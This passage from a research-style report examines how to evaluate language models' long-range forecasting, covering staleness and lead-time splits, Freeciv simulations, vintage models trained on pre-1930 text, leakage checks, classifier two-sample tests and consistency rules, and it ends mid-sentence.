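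Search raised the average skill score of all ten models, but it lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint. Three of those six were at the first checkpoint, where the models were missing the least news. On politics questions, search made seven of the ten models worse.

One weakness of this design for a horizon split is that the same checkpoint can fall at very different lead times. After 25% of its life, a two-day market has a day and a half left, while a 337-day market has about 253 days left. The evaluator should group forecasts by days remaining until the deadline, not until the actual close, because the closing date can depend on the outcome.

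Second, Lee and colleagues required only that markets resolve after the latest model cutoff, in October 2025. A 337-day market that closed by the end of January 2026 must have opened by the end of February 2025. A model with an October cutoff could therefore have read about eight months of news published after the market's first forecast date. This negative staleness makes forecasts with the longest lead times look more accurate, and those are the forecasts a horizon split would hold out.

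Yang and colleagues' live benchmark, Prophet Arena, avoids this problem because models forecast before the events resolve. Each forecast comes halfway between the previous one and the close. An event that enters the pool 64 days ahead gets forecasts at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, then at 12 and 6 hours. Only four of those nine are made more than a week ahead, so a plain average would mostly measure short-range forecasting.

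In Yang and colleagues' results, as in *TimeSeek*, raw Brier scores improved as the close approached, and the market overtook the leading models. Averaged over lead times, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187. Yang and colleagues dropped forecasts from the last three hours, which mostly test access to breaking news. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the events resolved before 11 October, so its longest lead time was at most about ten weeks.

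### Comparing short questions with long ones

The other design compares questions that were due to resolve soon with different questions that were due to resolve much later. It needs only one forecast per question, but the two groups may differ in much more than horizon. Sports made up 76% of Prophet Arena's events, and few people ask about a match several years ahead. Worse performance on long-horizon questions could therefore come from a shift in topic, such as from sports to geopolitics, rather than from the longer horizon.

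Base rates also change with the deadline. In the earlier example of events with a 30% chance of happening within 12 years, a perfect forecaster would score 0.08 on three-year questions and 0.21 on 12-year ones, so its raw score would worsen by 0.13 with no loss of skill. A separate reference forecast for each horizon corrects for this, but not for the change of subject.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) combines the two designs. Each of its database-generated questions, such as whether protests in Niger will have increased by at least 10%, has eight resolution dates, set at 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years after the forecast. All eight forecasts share a subject and a forecast date, so staleness is constant and only lead time varies. Because the benchmark issues new questions every two weeks and a standard set of models answers them repeatedly, an evaluator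 can also keep lead time constant and let staleness grow. Each horizon still needs its own base rate as a reference, because a share price is much more likely to have risen after ten years than after a week.

Most of the long-horizon answers don't exist yet. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so by October 2026 the longest lead time with a known answer was one year. The first three-year answers are due in July 2027 and the first ten-year ones in 2034. A model that joins the main leaderboard after 50 days has database results at only 7 and 30 days. The leaderboard also ranks forecasters by an average score, in which good forecasts a week ahead can offset bad ones a year ahead.

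For market questions that are still open, the original design scores a forecast by its distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This gives an early score on questions with distant deadlines, but the score measures agreement with the crowd. Karger, Bastani and colleagues justify this method by noting that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as resolution approaches, but that justification is weakest for the questions furthest from resolution.

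### Long horizons in a strategy game

Evaluators can get answers immediately if they simulate a world and run it forward. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, research technologies and fight wars. Computer players play a newly generated game to turn 60, where the evaluators pause it. The forecaster reads a report of about 300 lines with six maps, then answers questions about turns 90, 120 and so on up to 270. The evaluators then continue the game and score the answers.

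No model can have read about a newly generated game, so none can remember its outcome. The report contains all the evidence about the game, so an old model is no more out of date than a new one. Only the lead time varies, from 30 to 210 turns. Every deadline passes within the simulation, so early resolution can't bias the pool.

Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on yes-or-no questions about turn 90. Their average was 0.287 at turn 210 and 0.264 at turn 270, both worse than the score from always answering 50%. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about the state of the game at turn 60, so they had understood the reports.

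Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used the same games to study forecasts of quantities, such as how much gold a civilisation will have. The models gave five percentiles for each quantity: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. A stated 90th percentile of 600 means that the forecaster sees a 90% chance of an outcome at or below 600. The score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

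$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most $z$, $y$ is the outcome, and the indicator is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the integrand is the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast about whether the quantity will exceed $z$. CRPS integrates these scores over all thresholds.

They compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The rank correlation is positive when more capable models forecast better and negative when they forecast worse. Across 28 models, it was +0.67 at turn 90 and −0.42 at turn 270 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). A ranking of models based on short lead times would have been partly reversed at the longest one.

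### Errors that a threshold question misses

The yes-or-no questions gave the opposite result, with a correlation of +0.45 across 27 models. To rule out question wording as the cause, Merrill and colleagues turned the percentile forecasts into probabilities that a quantity would exceed its median outcome. On four of the quantities, these probabilities correlated with capability at +0.50, while the CRPS of the same forecasts correlated at −0.51.

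An invented example shows how this can happen. Two forecasters predict how much gold a treasury holds, and it turns out to hold 300. CRPS can be approximated by a penalty on each stated percentile. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is a tenth of the distance between the percentile and the outcome if the outcome is lower, and nine tenths if it is higher.

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
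|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 250 gold | 60% | 80% |
| Brier score on that question | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Stated 90th percentile | 600 | 6,000 |
| Penalty on the 90th percentile | 30 | 570 |

The bold forecaster wins on the threshold question, which ignores how far above 250 the forecast extends, and loses badly on the upper tail.

The more capable models behaved like the bold forecaster. When a civilisation was growing, they raised their upper percentiles to match, but wars and conquests often ended the growth. On the four quantities that often decline (treasury, territory, population and number of cities), the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at turn 90 to −0.57 at turn 270. At the 10th percentile, the correlation stayed roughly flat. The correlation at turn 270 was positive for the other two quantities, the number of technologies and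 the overall score, which seldom or never fall for long.

At turn 270, outcomes on the four quantities fell below the models' stated 90th percentile only 61% of the time, so the upper percentiles tended to be too low. More capable models came closer to 90%, even though their CRPS was larger. Calibration depends on how often outcomes exceed a percentile, whereas CRPS also depends on how far forecasts are from outcomes, so a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many small improvements. An evaluator who cares about calibration at long horizons should therefore report both calibration and CRPS.

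The result also has statistical weaknesses. All 330 questions at each horizon come from the same eleven games, and the confidence interval accounts for variation in the choice of models but not in the choice of games. Without the treasury questions, the correlation at turn 270 weakens to −0.26 and is no longer significant. But the correlation strengthens to −0.68 when the researchers keep only the most capable model from each of 16 families of releases, so near-duplicate models don't explain it.

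The same pattern appeared outside the game. The correlation was −0.54 for unlabelled COVID-19 case numbers from 60 countries, −0.67 for US house prices three years after the end of 2005, and −0.59 for prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, up to four years ahead. Merrill and colleagues chose these series because the growth had ended, so we can't tell from them how often models would fail in this way.

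Their measles data are a fairer test. They cover 1,339 seasons in US states from 1928 to 1962, chosen without regard to how severe each outbreak was. The correlation fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks. It did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively. In simulated data, exponential epidemics that peaked and declined produced a correlation of −0.62, but straight-line growth followed by a crash produced +0.61, so a crash alone is not enough to cause the reversal.

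Telling the models what the numbers represented turned the COVID-19 correlation positive but made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of late-1980s Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them, but its median followed the trend and was about seven million times too high.

### What a game can show about the world

A game can show that a method fails even under favourable conditions. In Freeciv, short-range accuracy did not identify the best long-range forecasters, even though the evidence was complete and staleness played no part. That is a reason not to assume, without evidence, that it would identify them in the real world. A success in the game would be weaker evidence, because the game's rules are fixed and its computer players follow programmed strategies. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays real news events, calls the dynamics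 of games and simulations "imperfect proxies for societal evolution".

To check whether the same models do well in games and on real questions, Lee, Merrill and Karger compared 30 models' Brier scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's database questions. The rank correlation was 0.63 for turn 90, 0.17 for turn 210 and 0.48 for turn 270. It was highest at the shortest lead time, and most of the questions ForecastBench has been able to score also have short lead times. No comparable set of resolved real questions exists for checking the game's longest horizons.

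*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger Freeciv benchmark with 475 games. Its overall score correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with three real-world forecasting benchmarks, but each comparison used only four to six models. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach 0.95 with four models or 0.81 with six. Li, Yu and colleagues argue that the game tracks forecasting ability more closely than general capability, but its pooled correlation with the forecasting benchmarks was 0.73, slightly below its correlation of 0.76 with a general capability index.

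In a game, an evaluator can also see what would have happened without a policy by copying a saved game, changing one thing and running both versions. Li, Yu and colleagues made changes to Freeciv games, such as adding money to a treasury or altering a civilisation's attitudes, and asked models to predict the effects. Most models predicted the direction better than chance. But on a scale where predicting no effect scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, all eleven models scored below 0 on the standard games, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Models changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had a negligible or irrelevant effect, as for real ones. These results are discouraging for forecasts of a policy's effects, although Freeciv is very different from a national economy.

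### The distance to fifty years

The longest lead times with known answers are tiny fractions of fifty years.

| Source | Longest lead time scored | Share of fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (GPT-5 in Prophet Arena) | about 10 weeks | 0.4% |
| Lee and colleagues (*TimeSeek*) | about 334 days | 1.8% |
| Karger, Bastani and colleagues (ForecastBench's database questions) | 1 year | 2% |
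| Merrill and colleagues (hyperinflation) | 4 years | 8% |
| Lee, Merrill and Karger (Freeciv) | 210 turns | no calendar equivalent |

The four-year forecasts concern past events, which may appear in newer models' training data, although the numbers were unlabeled. Models trained only on old text can be tested on forecasts decades ahead, but they are much weaker than current models.

These results don't justify extrapolating from scores at a week, a month and a year to a score at fifty years. In the game, the average Brier score got worse until turn 210 and then improved, and the ranking of models changed along the way. A year is also too short for many of the things that could decide whether the policy leaves the country better off, such as several changes of government or a generation growing up under it.

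## Using models trained only on old text as long-range tests

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen year. Evaluators can use one to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the answers. For example, they can ask a model trained on text from before 1930 about 1980 and check its forecasts against what happened. Any event after the cutoff can become a hidden question. The model forecasts from its own cutoff, so in principle its information is current as of the forecast date, and the whole gap between the cutoff and the event is lead time.

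A model used for this kind of test has to be trained from scratch on old text. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) tested an alternative that takes less compute, in which a model trained on text up to 2022 is trained further on a billion tokens of older text. The paper measured how much probability models assigned to the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. Models adapted to text from two years before the inaugurations assigned the names higher probability than models that had never been trained on later text. The extra training had hidden some of the later information without erasing it.

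### Dating and cleaning the text

Library catalogue dates are an unreliable guide to when a text was written. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Nearly all of the text came from books digitised by Harvard's library, which records a primary date for each item. For a book, this is the year of printing, but for a journal or an annual report it can be the year the series began, so the training data included some volumes printed after 1913. TypewriterLM could generate the statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because of a volume in a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882.

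Old books can also contain newer material, such as an editor's introduction, footnotes or a library's stamp. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained small models on Polish text published up to 1918 and searched the corpus for years after 1918 and for words that came into use later, such as "gestapo". Neither sign is fully reliable. One apparent "1989" was a scanning error for 1289, and 1968 appeared as the end date of a loan issued in 1908. The search also missed later translations of older works, including volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s. Kocur removed 2.5% of the text and estimates that later writing still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus, though the share could be higher.

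Scanning adds errors of its own. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In its experiments, models trained on ordinary scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning systems built on language models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

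### Tuning without modern text

A newly trained model only continues text, so developers tune it to answer questions. The usual tuning data comes from living people or modern language models and would reintroduce knowledge that the cutoff excluded. Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to converse with it, and they acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits. In a forecasting test, a judge trained on later text may also reward answers that match what happened later in the century.

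Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for their tuning data, in which every answer could use only words from a particular passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model still wrote the instructions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked. After training on those examples, TypewriterLM wrote instructions for about 288,000 more answers.

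### Questions that made sense at the time

Even a model with a reliable training cutoff can misinterpret a question that relies on later events. When Kocur asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest Polish model answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a dynastic one.

Rewording solves only part of the problem. A person in 1930 could have understood the question "Will Germany have two governments in 1980?", but hardly anyone would have thought to ask it. A set of such questions would reveal the century's surprises, just as questions written from news stories do. A safer method is to take quantities and disputes from yearbooks and newspapers published just before the cutoff, and write the questions before looking up what happened.

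The style of the questions also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in older prose, the scores of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 (a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text up to 1900) rose by about 4 points, while those of two modern models fell by 7 and 12 points.

### Why surprise is not a forecast

The best-known long-range result from a vintage model measures surprise. Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how improbable the model found each one. The unit is bits per byte:

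$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}.$$

A lower number means the model found the text more predictable. Average surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

$P(\text{text})$ is the probability of a particular string of words, so it combines how likely the event was with how likely anyone was to describe it in those words. The wording can easily have the larger effect, so this curve is not a clean measure of how foresight decays. If an event's probability falls from certainty to 1%, the text's surprise rises by 6.6 bits, or 0.08 bits per byte for an 80-byte sentence. When Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on another set of events, talkie's average surprise rose by 0.47, from 1.14 before the cutoff to 1.61 after it.

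New vocabulary alone can cause a large rise in bits per byte. Kocur found that the two larger models scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher on Polish terms from after 1918 than on terms of the period, a gap that modern Polish models didn't show. The initials NKWD, for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17 bits per byte, or about 33 bits for four letters. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, so the low score doesn't mean that the model expected the war.

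The levelling off is also hard to interpret. A forecaster's uncertainty should generally keep growing with distance, but unfamiliar wording may have a similar effect whether it is 40 or 80 years ahead. Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, had a proportional rise of 42% on events after its 2023 cutoff, compared with 41% for talkie, even though Llama's events were at most about two years ahead. The comparison uses only 38 events, but it suggests the size of the rise is a poor guide to distance.

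Surprise can't measure calibration because every event on the list happened, and calibration also requires probabilities for events that didn't happen. The evaluator could instead give the model a question and compare the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a surprise of 3 bits and "no" has 5, "yes" is four times as likely, so the forecast is 80%. The wording of the question is the same for both answers, so most of the effect of vocabulary cancels.

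*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It compares the probability a model gives to a genuine historical answer with those it gives to several false ones, and computes Brier scores. The untuned version of talkie scored 0.157, and a twin model trained on modern web text scored 0.163. But the questions concern the years 1831 to 1930, which talkie had read about, and differences in style between the answers affect the scores. The result shows that talkie fits its period slightly better than its twin, but provides no evidence about talkie's forecasts.

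Asking talkie, a model trained only on old text, for its opinion does not measure how well it forecasts. According to The Decoder, it ruled out a second world war because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but this is a single forecast without a probability. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* objects that talkie's announcement makes claims about forecasting without evidence that others could reproduce, though Levine and colleagues call their surprise test an early attempt.

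### Does the model respect its cutoff?

To check what information vintage models have and what they shouldn't have, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events dated 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They asked the models to explain each event and give its year. They removed descriptions that contained a year and events that a modern model got wrong, which left 1,744 questions. The modern model also graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail, and the relaxed standard required only the detail.

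| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, untuned | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low rates after the cutoff are encouraging, but they reflect weak memory as well as clean data. TypewriterLM gave a strictly correct answer for only one of the 1,168 events after 1913, but it also did so for only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to know. If it recalls leaked events as poorly as legitimate ones, its training text may cover between 1% and 3% of the later events. The same caution applies to talkie, which Levine and colleagues say knows some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

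Tuning made talkie far better at answering questions, but modern models influenced it during that stage. An evaluator should therefore test both versions, using the yes-or-no comparison for the untuned one.

A firm cutoff also doesn't give a model a clear sense of the date. Most of TypewriterLM's text is from the nineteenth century, so its picture of the world in 1913 may be decades old. Underwood and colleagues asked the tuned talkie to write as if in particular years, and its passages seemed, on average, to come from about 13 years after the year requested. When asked about 2026, talkie described steamships linking London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. Some of what these models learned is therefore out of date even at the cutoff, and the cutoff date doesn't show how much.

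### The same question from several distances

With a family of models that have different cutoffs, an evaluator can keep the question fixed and change only how far ahead the model must forecast. Ranke-4B is a set of 4-billion-parameter models that, according to daily.dev, have cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. They could forecast the state of Europe in 1950 from 37, 21, 17, 11 and 4 years away. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so its longest forecast that can already be checked spans 27 years. Drinkall and colleagues trained the TiMaGPT series, which covers 2011 to 2022. Its models have only 117 million parameters and score no better than chance on two tests of common sense.

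Models with different training cutoffs can differ in more than how far ahead they have to forecast. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compares yearly versions of pretrained models on the same financial forecasts. The version whose training data ended just before the forecast date usually had a smaller error than the next three versions, although they had trained on later data. Each version is trained separately, so two versions also differ in ways unrelated to the added year. An evaluator would need several models for each cutoff to average out these differences.

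*Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) uses ChronoGPT to look for leakage by giving the same old text to different versions of the model. The texts are Wikipedia biographies of people who were alive at the time and died later, and a small classifier tries to predict the year of death from the model's internal states. In a pilot, the classifier missed the year even when the researchers had written it at the start of the text, because they were reading the model's states too far from it. A failure to detect leakage may therefore result from where the states are read.

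### Measuring calibration at 10, 30 and 60 years

The existing models already reach the distances that matter for the fifty-year policy.

| Model | Cutoff | 10 years ahead | 30 years ahead | 60 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1910 | 1930 | 1960 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1923 | 1943 | 1973 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1940 | 1960 | 1990 |
| Ranke-4B, latest version | 1946 | 1956 | 1976 | 2006 |

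To measure calibration, an evaluator could write several hundred questions for each cutoff from documents of the final year before it, such as whether a country's population will pass a certain figure or a border will still be in place. Each question would have deadlines 1, 10, 30 and 60 years ahead, and the one-year forecasts would serve as the familiar part of the split. The evaluator would ask each question in positive and negative forms, convert the model's "yes" and "no" probabilities into a forecast of the event for each form, and average the two. Searching the training text for the outcomes would catch some leaks. The evaluator would then need to compare the scores at each deadline with a separate reference, such as the base rate or a continuation of the recent trend, and compare reliability and resolution across the four deadlines.

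As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts worsen with distance, and Luo and colleagues list forecasting from the past as future work.

Clustering would make small drops harder to detect. If talkie's 300 questions for each deadline fell into six groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the smallest drop the evaluator could reliably detect would rise from 0.057 to about 0.14, which is more than most of the drops measured in shorter tests. Adding questions about 1940 would help little because their outcomes would depend on many of the same events. Adding cutoffs would help more if their forecasts covered different periods.

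The choice of cutoff also affects the result. Luo and colleagues stopped at 1913 because the First World War began the next year, so a forecaster at that date faces two world wars within its 30-year horizon. A test starting in 1946 would cover a calmer period for Europe. Nobody knows which period is more like the next fifty years, but the gap between the two results would roughly show how much the answer depends on the period a test happens to cover.

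The existing models are also weak. On a four-choice test of everyday reasoning where guessing gets 25%, TypewriterLM scored 36% and talkie 50%, against 66% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. A model that barely understands a question may give poor probabilities at every lead time, which would make it hard to measure the effect of a longer one. Larger vintage models would help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Until then, an evaluator could train models of several sizes on the same text, as Kocur did, and check whether calibration at 60 years improves with size. It may not, since more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities in the strategy game.

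## Checking whether a split resembles the questions it stands for

An evaluator can check a split's fidelity only indirectly, because the target questions have no scores to compare with those on the hidden part. The evaluator can check whether the two sets of questions look alike, whether the model treats them alike, whether the drop in score on a mild split predicts the drop on a harsher one, and how the model did on the few target questions that unexpectedly get answers.

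### Telling hidden questions from target questions

One check is to train a classifier to tell hidden questions from target questions. If it can't beat guessing, the two sets are alike in every way that this classifier can detect. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of ways to compare datasets, describes this as a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

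1. Take equal numbers of hidden and target questions and label each with the set it came from.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the classifier on the training part.
4. Record the share of test questions that it labels correctly.
5. Compare that share with what guessing would produce.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on $n$ test questions is roughly normal, with mean $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and variance $\tfrac{1}{4n}$. With 300 hidden and 300 target questions, and half of the 600 kept for testing, the standard deviation is 2.9 percentage points, so guessing would score above 54.8% one time in twenty.

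The best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the classifier scores 80%, then $d$ is about 0.6 or more, so the two distributions overlap by at most about 40%.

A split will nearly always fail this test when compared with real target questions. In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, the classifier separated machine-learning papers from different categories of the same conference in every trial, with only 138 to 394 papers to test on. Questions on different subjects should be just as easy to separate. The classifier's accuracy is more useful for comparing several sets against the same target questions, as in this invented example.

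| Resolved questions compared with the target questions | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar part | 95% |
| Part hidden by date | 94% |
| Part hidden by subject | 84% |
| Part hidden by date and subject | 80% |

Here the date split barely made the questions look more like the target questions, while the subject split made a clear difference.

The evaluator should also check which features the classifier relies on. If it relies on dates, such as the year 2076 in target questions, the evaluator can delete them and retrain it. If it relies on the subject or the lead time, that difference is part of the shift the split is supposed to imitate. Questions written from the same template should all go in either the training part or the test part, because otherwise the classifier can score well by memorising templates. This matters for ForecastBench, whose database questions follow only a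 few templates, according to Paleka and colleagues in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

The classifier's output can also help correct for differences between the hidden questions and the target questions. If it gives a hidden question a probability $f$ of being a target question, the evaluator can weight that question by $f/(1-f)$ when averaging scores. A question with $f = 0.8$ then gets a weight of 4, and one with $f = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.25. With 150 hidden questions of each kind, the weighted average would be only as precise as an ordinary average of about 170 questions.

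A small set can pass because the test is weak. With 50 test questions and a classifier whose true accuracy is 60%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls this kind of test underpowered and unsuitable for small datasets, partly because it must set some data aside.

Nobody appears to have published this test on resolved and target forecasting questions, so it is a proposal. The nearest published check compares only resolved questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compared its test sample with 23,150 ForecastBench entries that resolved after the model's cutoff. The system's Brier Index was about 72 on the sample and 69 on the larger set, mostly because the sample's market questions were easier.

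### Comparing the model's behaviour on both sets

A model may behave similarly on two sets of questions that a classifier can tell apart, or differently on two sets that look similar. The evaluator can compare the model's behavior on both sets without knowing any answers, by measuring how far its forecasts lie from 50%, how much rewording a question changes them, and how often they break the laws of probability.

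Most of the tools come from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote groups of related questions and tested whether the forecasts obeyed ten rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and two wordings of one question should get the same forecast. Another rule covers conditional forecasts. If a forecaster gives a policy a 50% chance of adoption, and growth a 40% chance if the policy is adopted, they should give a 20% chance to adoption followed by growth.

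They measure each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $r$, the profit is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-r)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,r}\right).$$

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more than 100% and score 0.010, the threshold for failing the test. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100% but score 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so a model that gives more extreme forecasts on target questions will look less consistent on them even if its errors are the same size in percentage points. The evaluator should therefore compare groups of questions with similar forecasts.

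Models break these rules often enough for a comparison to be informative. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the test about opposites on 58% of the pairs drawn from forecasting platforms, and its failure rate on the other nine rules ranged from 24% to 65%. Some of these failures are random, because a model can answer 48% and then 50% to the same question. The evaluator should first measure how much forecasts vary when the wording stays the same, and subtract that variation from the effect of rewording.

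In this invented example, the hidden part passes the check because the model behaves on it much as it does on the target questions.

| Model's behaviour | Familiar part | Hidden part | Target questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of forecasts from 50% | 32 points | 21 points | 20 points |
| Average change after rewording, beyond random variation | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| Share of pairs that fail the test about opposites | 15% | 28% | 30% |

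Consistency is somewhat related to accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models on resolved questions and measured how the forecasters' consistency violations correlated with their Brier scores.

| Rule | Correlation on questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation on questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
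| Event and opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some correlation is unsurprising, because better models tend to be better at everything. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge benchmark correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional rule did considerably better, but the rule about opposites was useless on one of the two sets.

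These correlations compare different forecasters on the same questions, while a fidelity check compares one forecaster on different questions. A model that becomes less consistent on a new set may not become equally less accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also adjusted a model's forecasts to follow certain consistency rules more closely. This reduced violations of those rules but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other rules. A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency tests by answering 50% to every question.

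Researchers also ran GPT-4o on related questions built from 900 synthetic questions that won't all resolve until 2028. They have therefore measured consistency on questions without answers, but judging a split by comparing consistency on its held-out part with consistency on the target questions is still a proposal.

### Testing whether one drop predicts another

An evaluator can check whether the drop in scores on a mild split predicts the drop on a harsher one, but can't observe the drop on the target questions. In an invented example, the evaluator splits questions by date, then fits a recalibration with and without each subject. The scores already account for difficulty.

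| Brier score | Subject included in the fit | Subject left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved before the cutoff | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Questions resolved after the cutoff | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Changing only the date lowers the score by 0.04, and changing only the subject lowers it by 0.03, but changing both lowers it by 0.12. The drop on the date split is only a third of the combined drop, and the sum of the two separate drops is still 0.05 too small. If the two scores for each question have a correlation of 0.75, 300 independent questions in each row are enough to detect a combined drop that exceeds this sum by about 0.04.

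The evaluator can then repeat the test with other models. If the models with the smallest date drops also have the smallest combined drops, the date split at least ranks them correctly. If they don't, the evaluator has little reason to trust its ranking on target questions, which also have longer lead times and less evidence.

The full test on language-model forecasters seems to be unpublished, but researchers have run several parts of it:

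- In the strategy game, the ranking of models at short horizons did not carry over to long ones.
- Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that a date split leaves familiarity with a subject intact. They add that a search for test data in the training collection couldn't reveal this, because it would correctly report that none of the test observations were there.
- *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that a model's score on the most recent year's data was the best predictor of its score on the following year's. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, the prediction errors grew as the gap between years widened, and the largest errors grew most. Two versions of GPT-5.6 got worse over time on one dataset and better on another, so the direction of the change on one dataset was no guide to the other.

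Researchers can directly measure how well a simulation matches the real condition when the real condition eventually produces answers. The test of simulated against true ignorance did this for an instruction to ignore later events, which proved a poor substitute for true ignorance. *FinForesight* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts, compared backtests with live forecasts over matching one-week windows. On questions about events, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.066 higher in the backtest than live when it used ordinary search. The gap was 0.068 when the search was restricted by date, but fell to 0.004 when a language model also filtered out leaks.

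This is good evidence that a backtest with strict leakage control can reproduce live performance a week ahead. In the same study, scores were higher before the models' cutoffs than after them in 25 of 27 comparisons, so a backtest on pre-cutoff questions would have been a poor guide to live performance. Nobody can compare backtest and live performance at a fifty-year horizon until those questions resolve.

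### Scoring target questions that resolve after all

Some questions that look unresolvable later get answers, for example when an archive opens or somebody proves an old conjecture. An evaluator can write a few hundred questions that look unresolvable now, list the evidence that would settle each question, and store the model's forecasts with the date. The evaluator then looks for answers every year and scores the forecasts on the questions that have resolved.

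The closest published experiment concerns open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success on 12 August 2026 and then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers dropped eight conjectures that were already solved and five with faulty wording.

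The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than forecasting 50% every time, and its ECE was 0.513. It still ranked the problems fairly well, giving a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. It solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

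This is a warning about stated probabilities on unfamiliar problems, but several features make it a weak test of fidelity:

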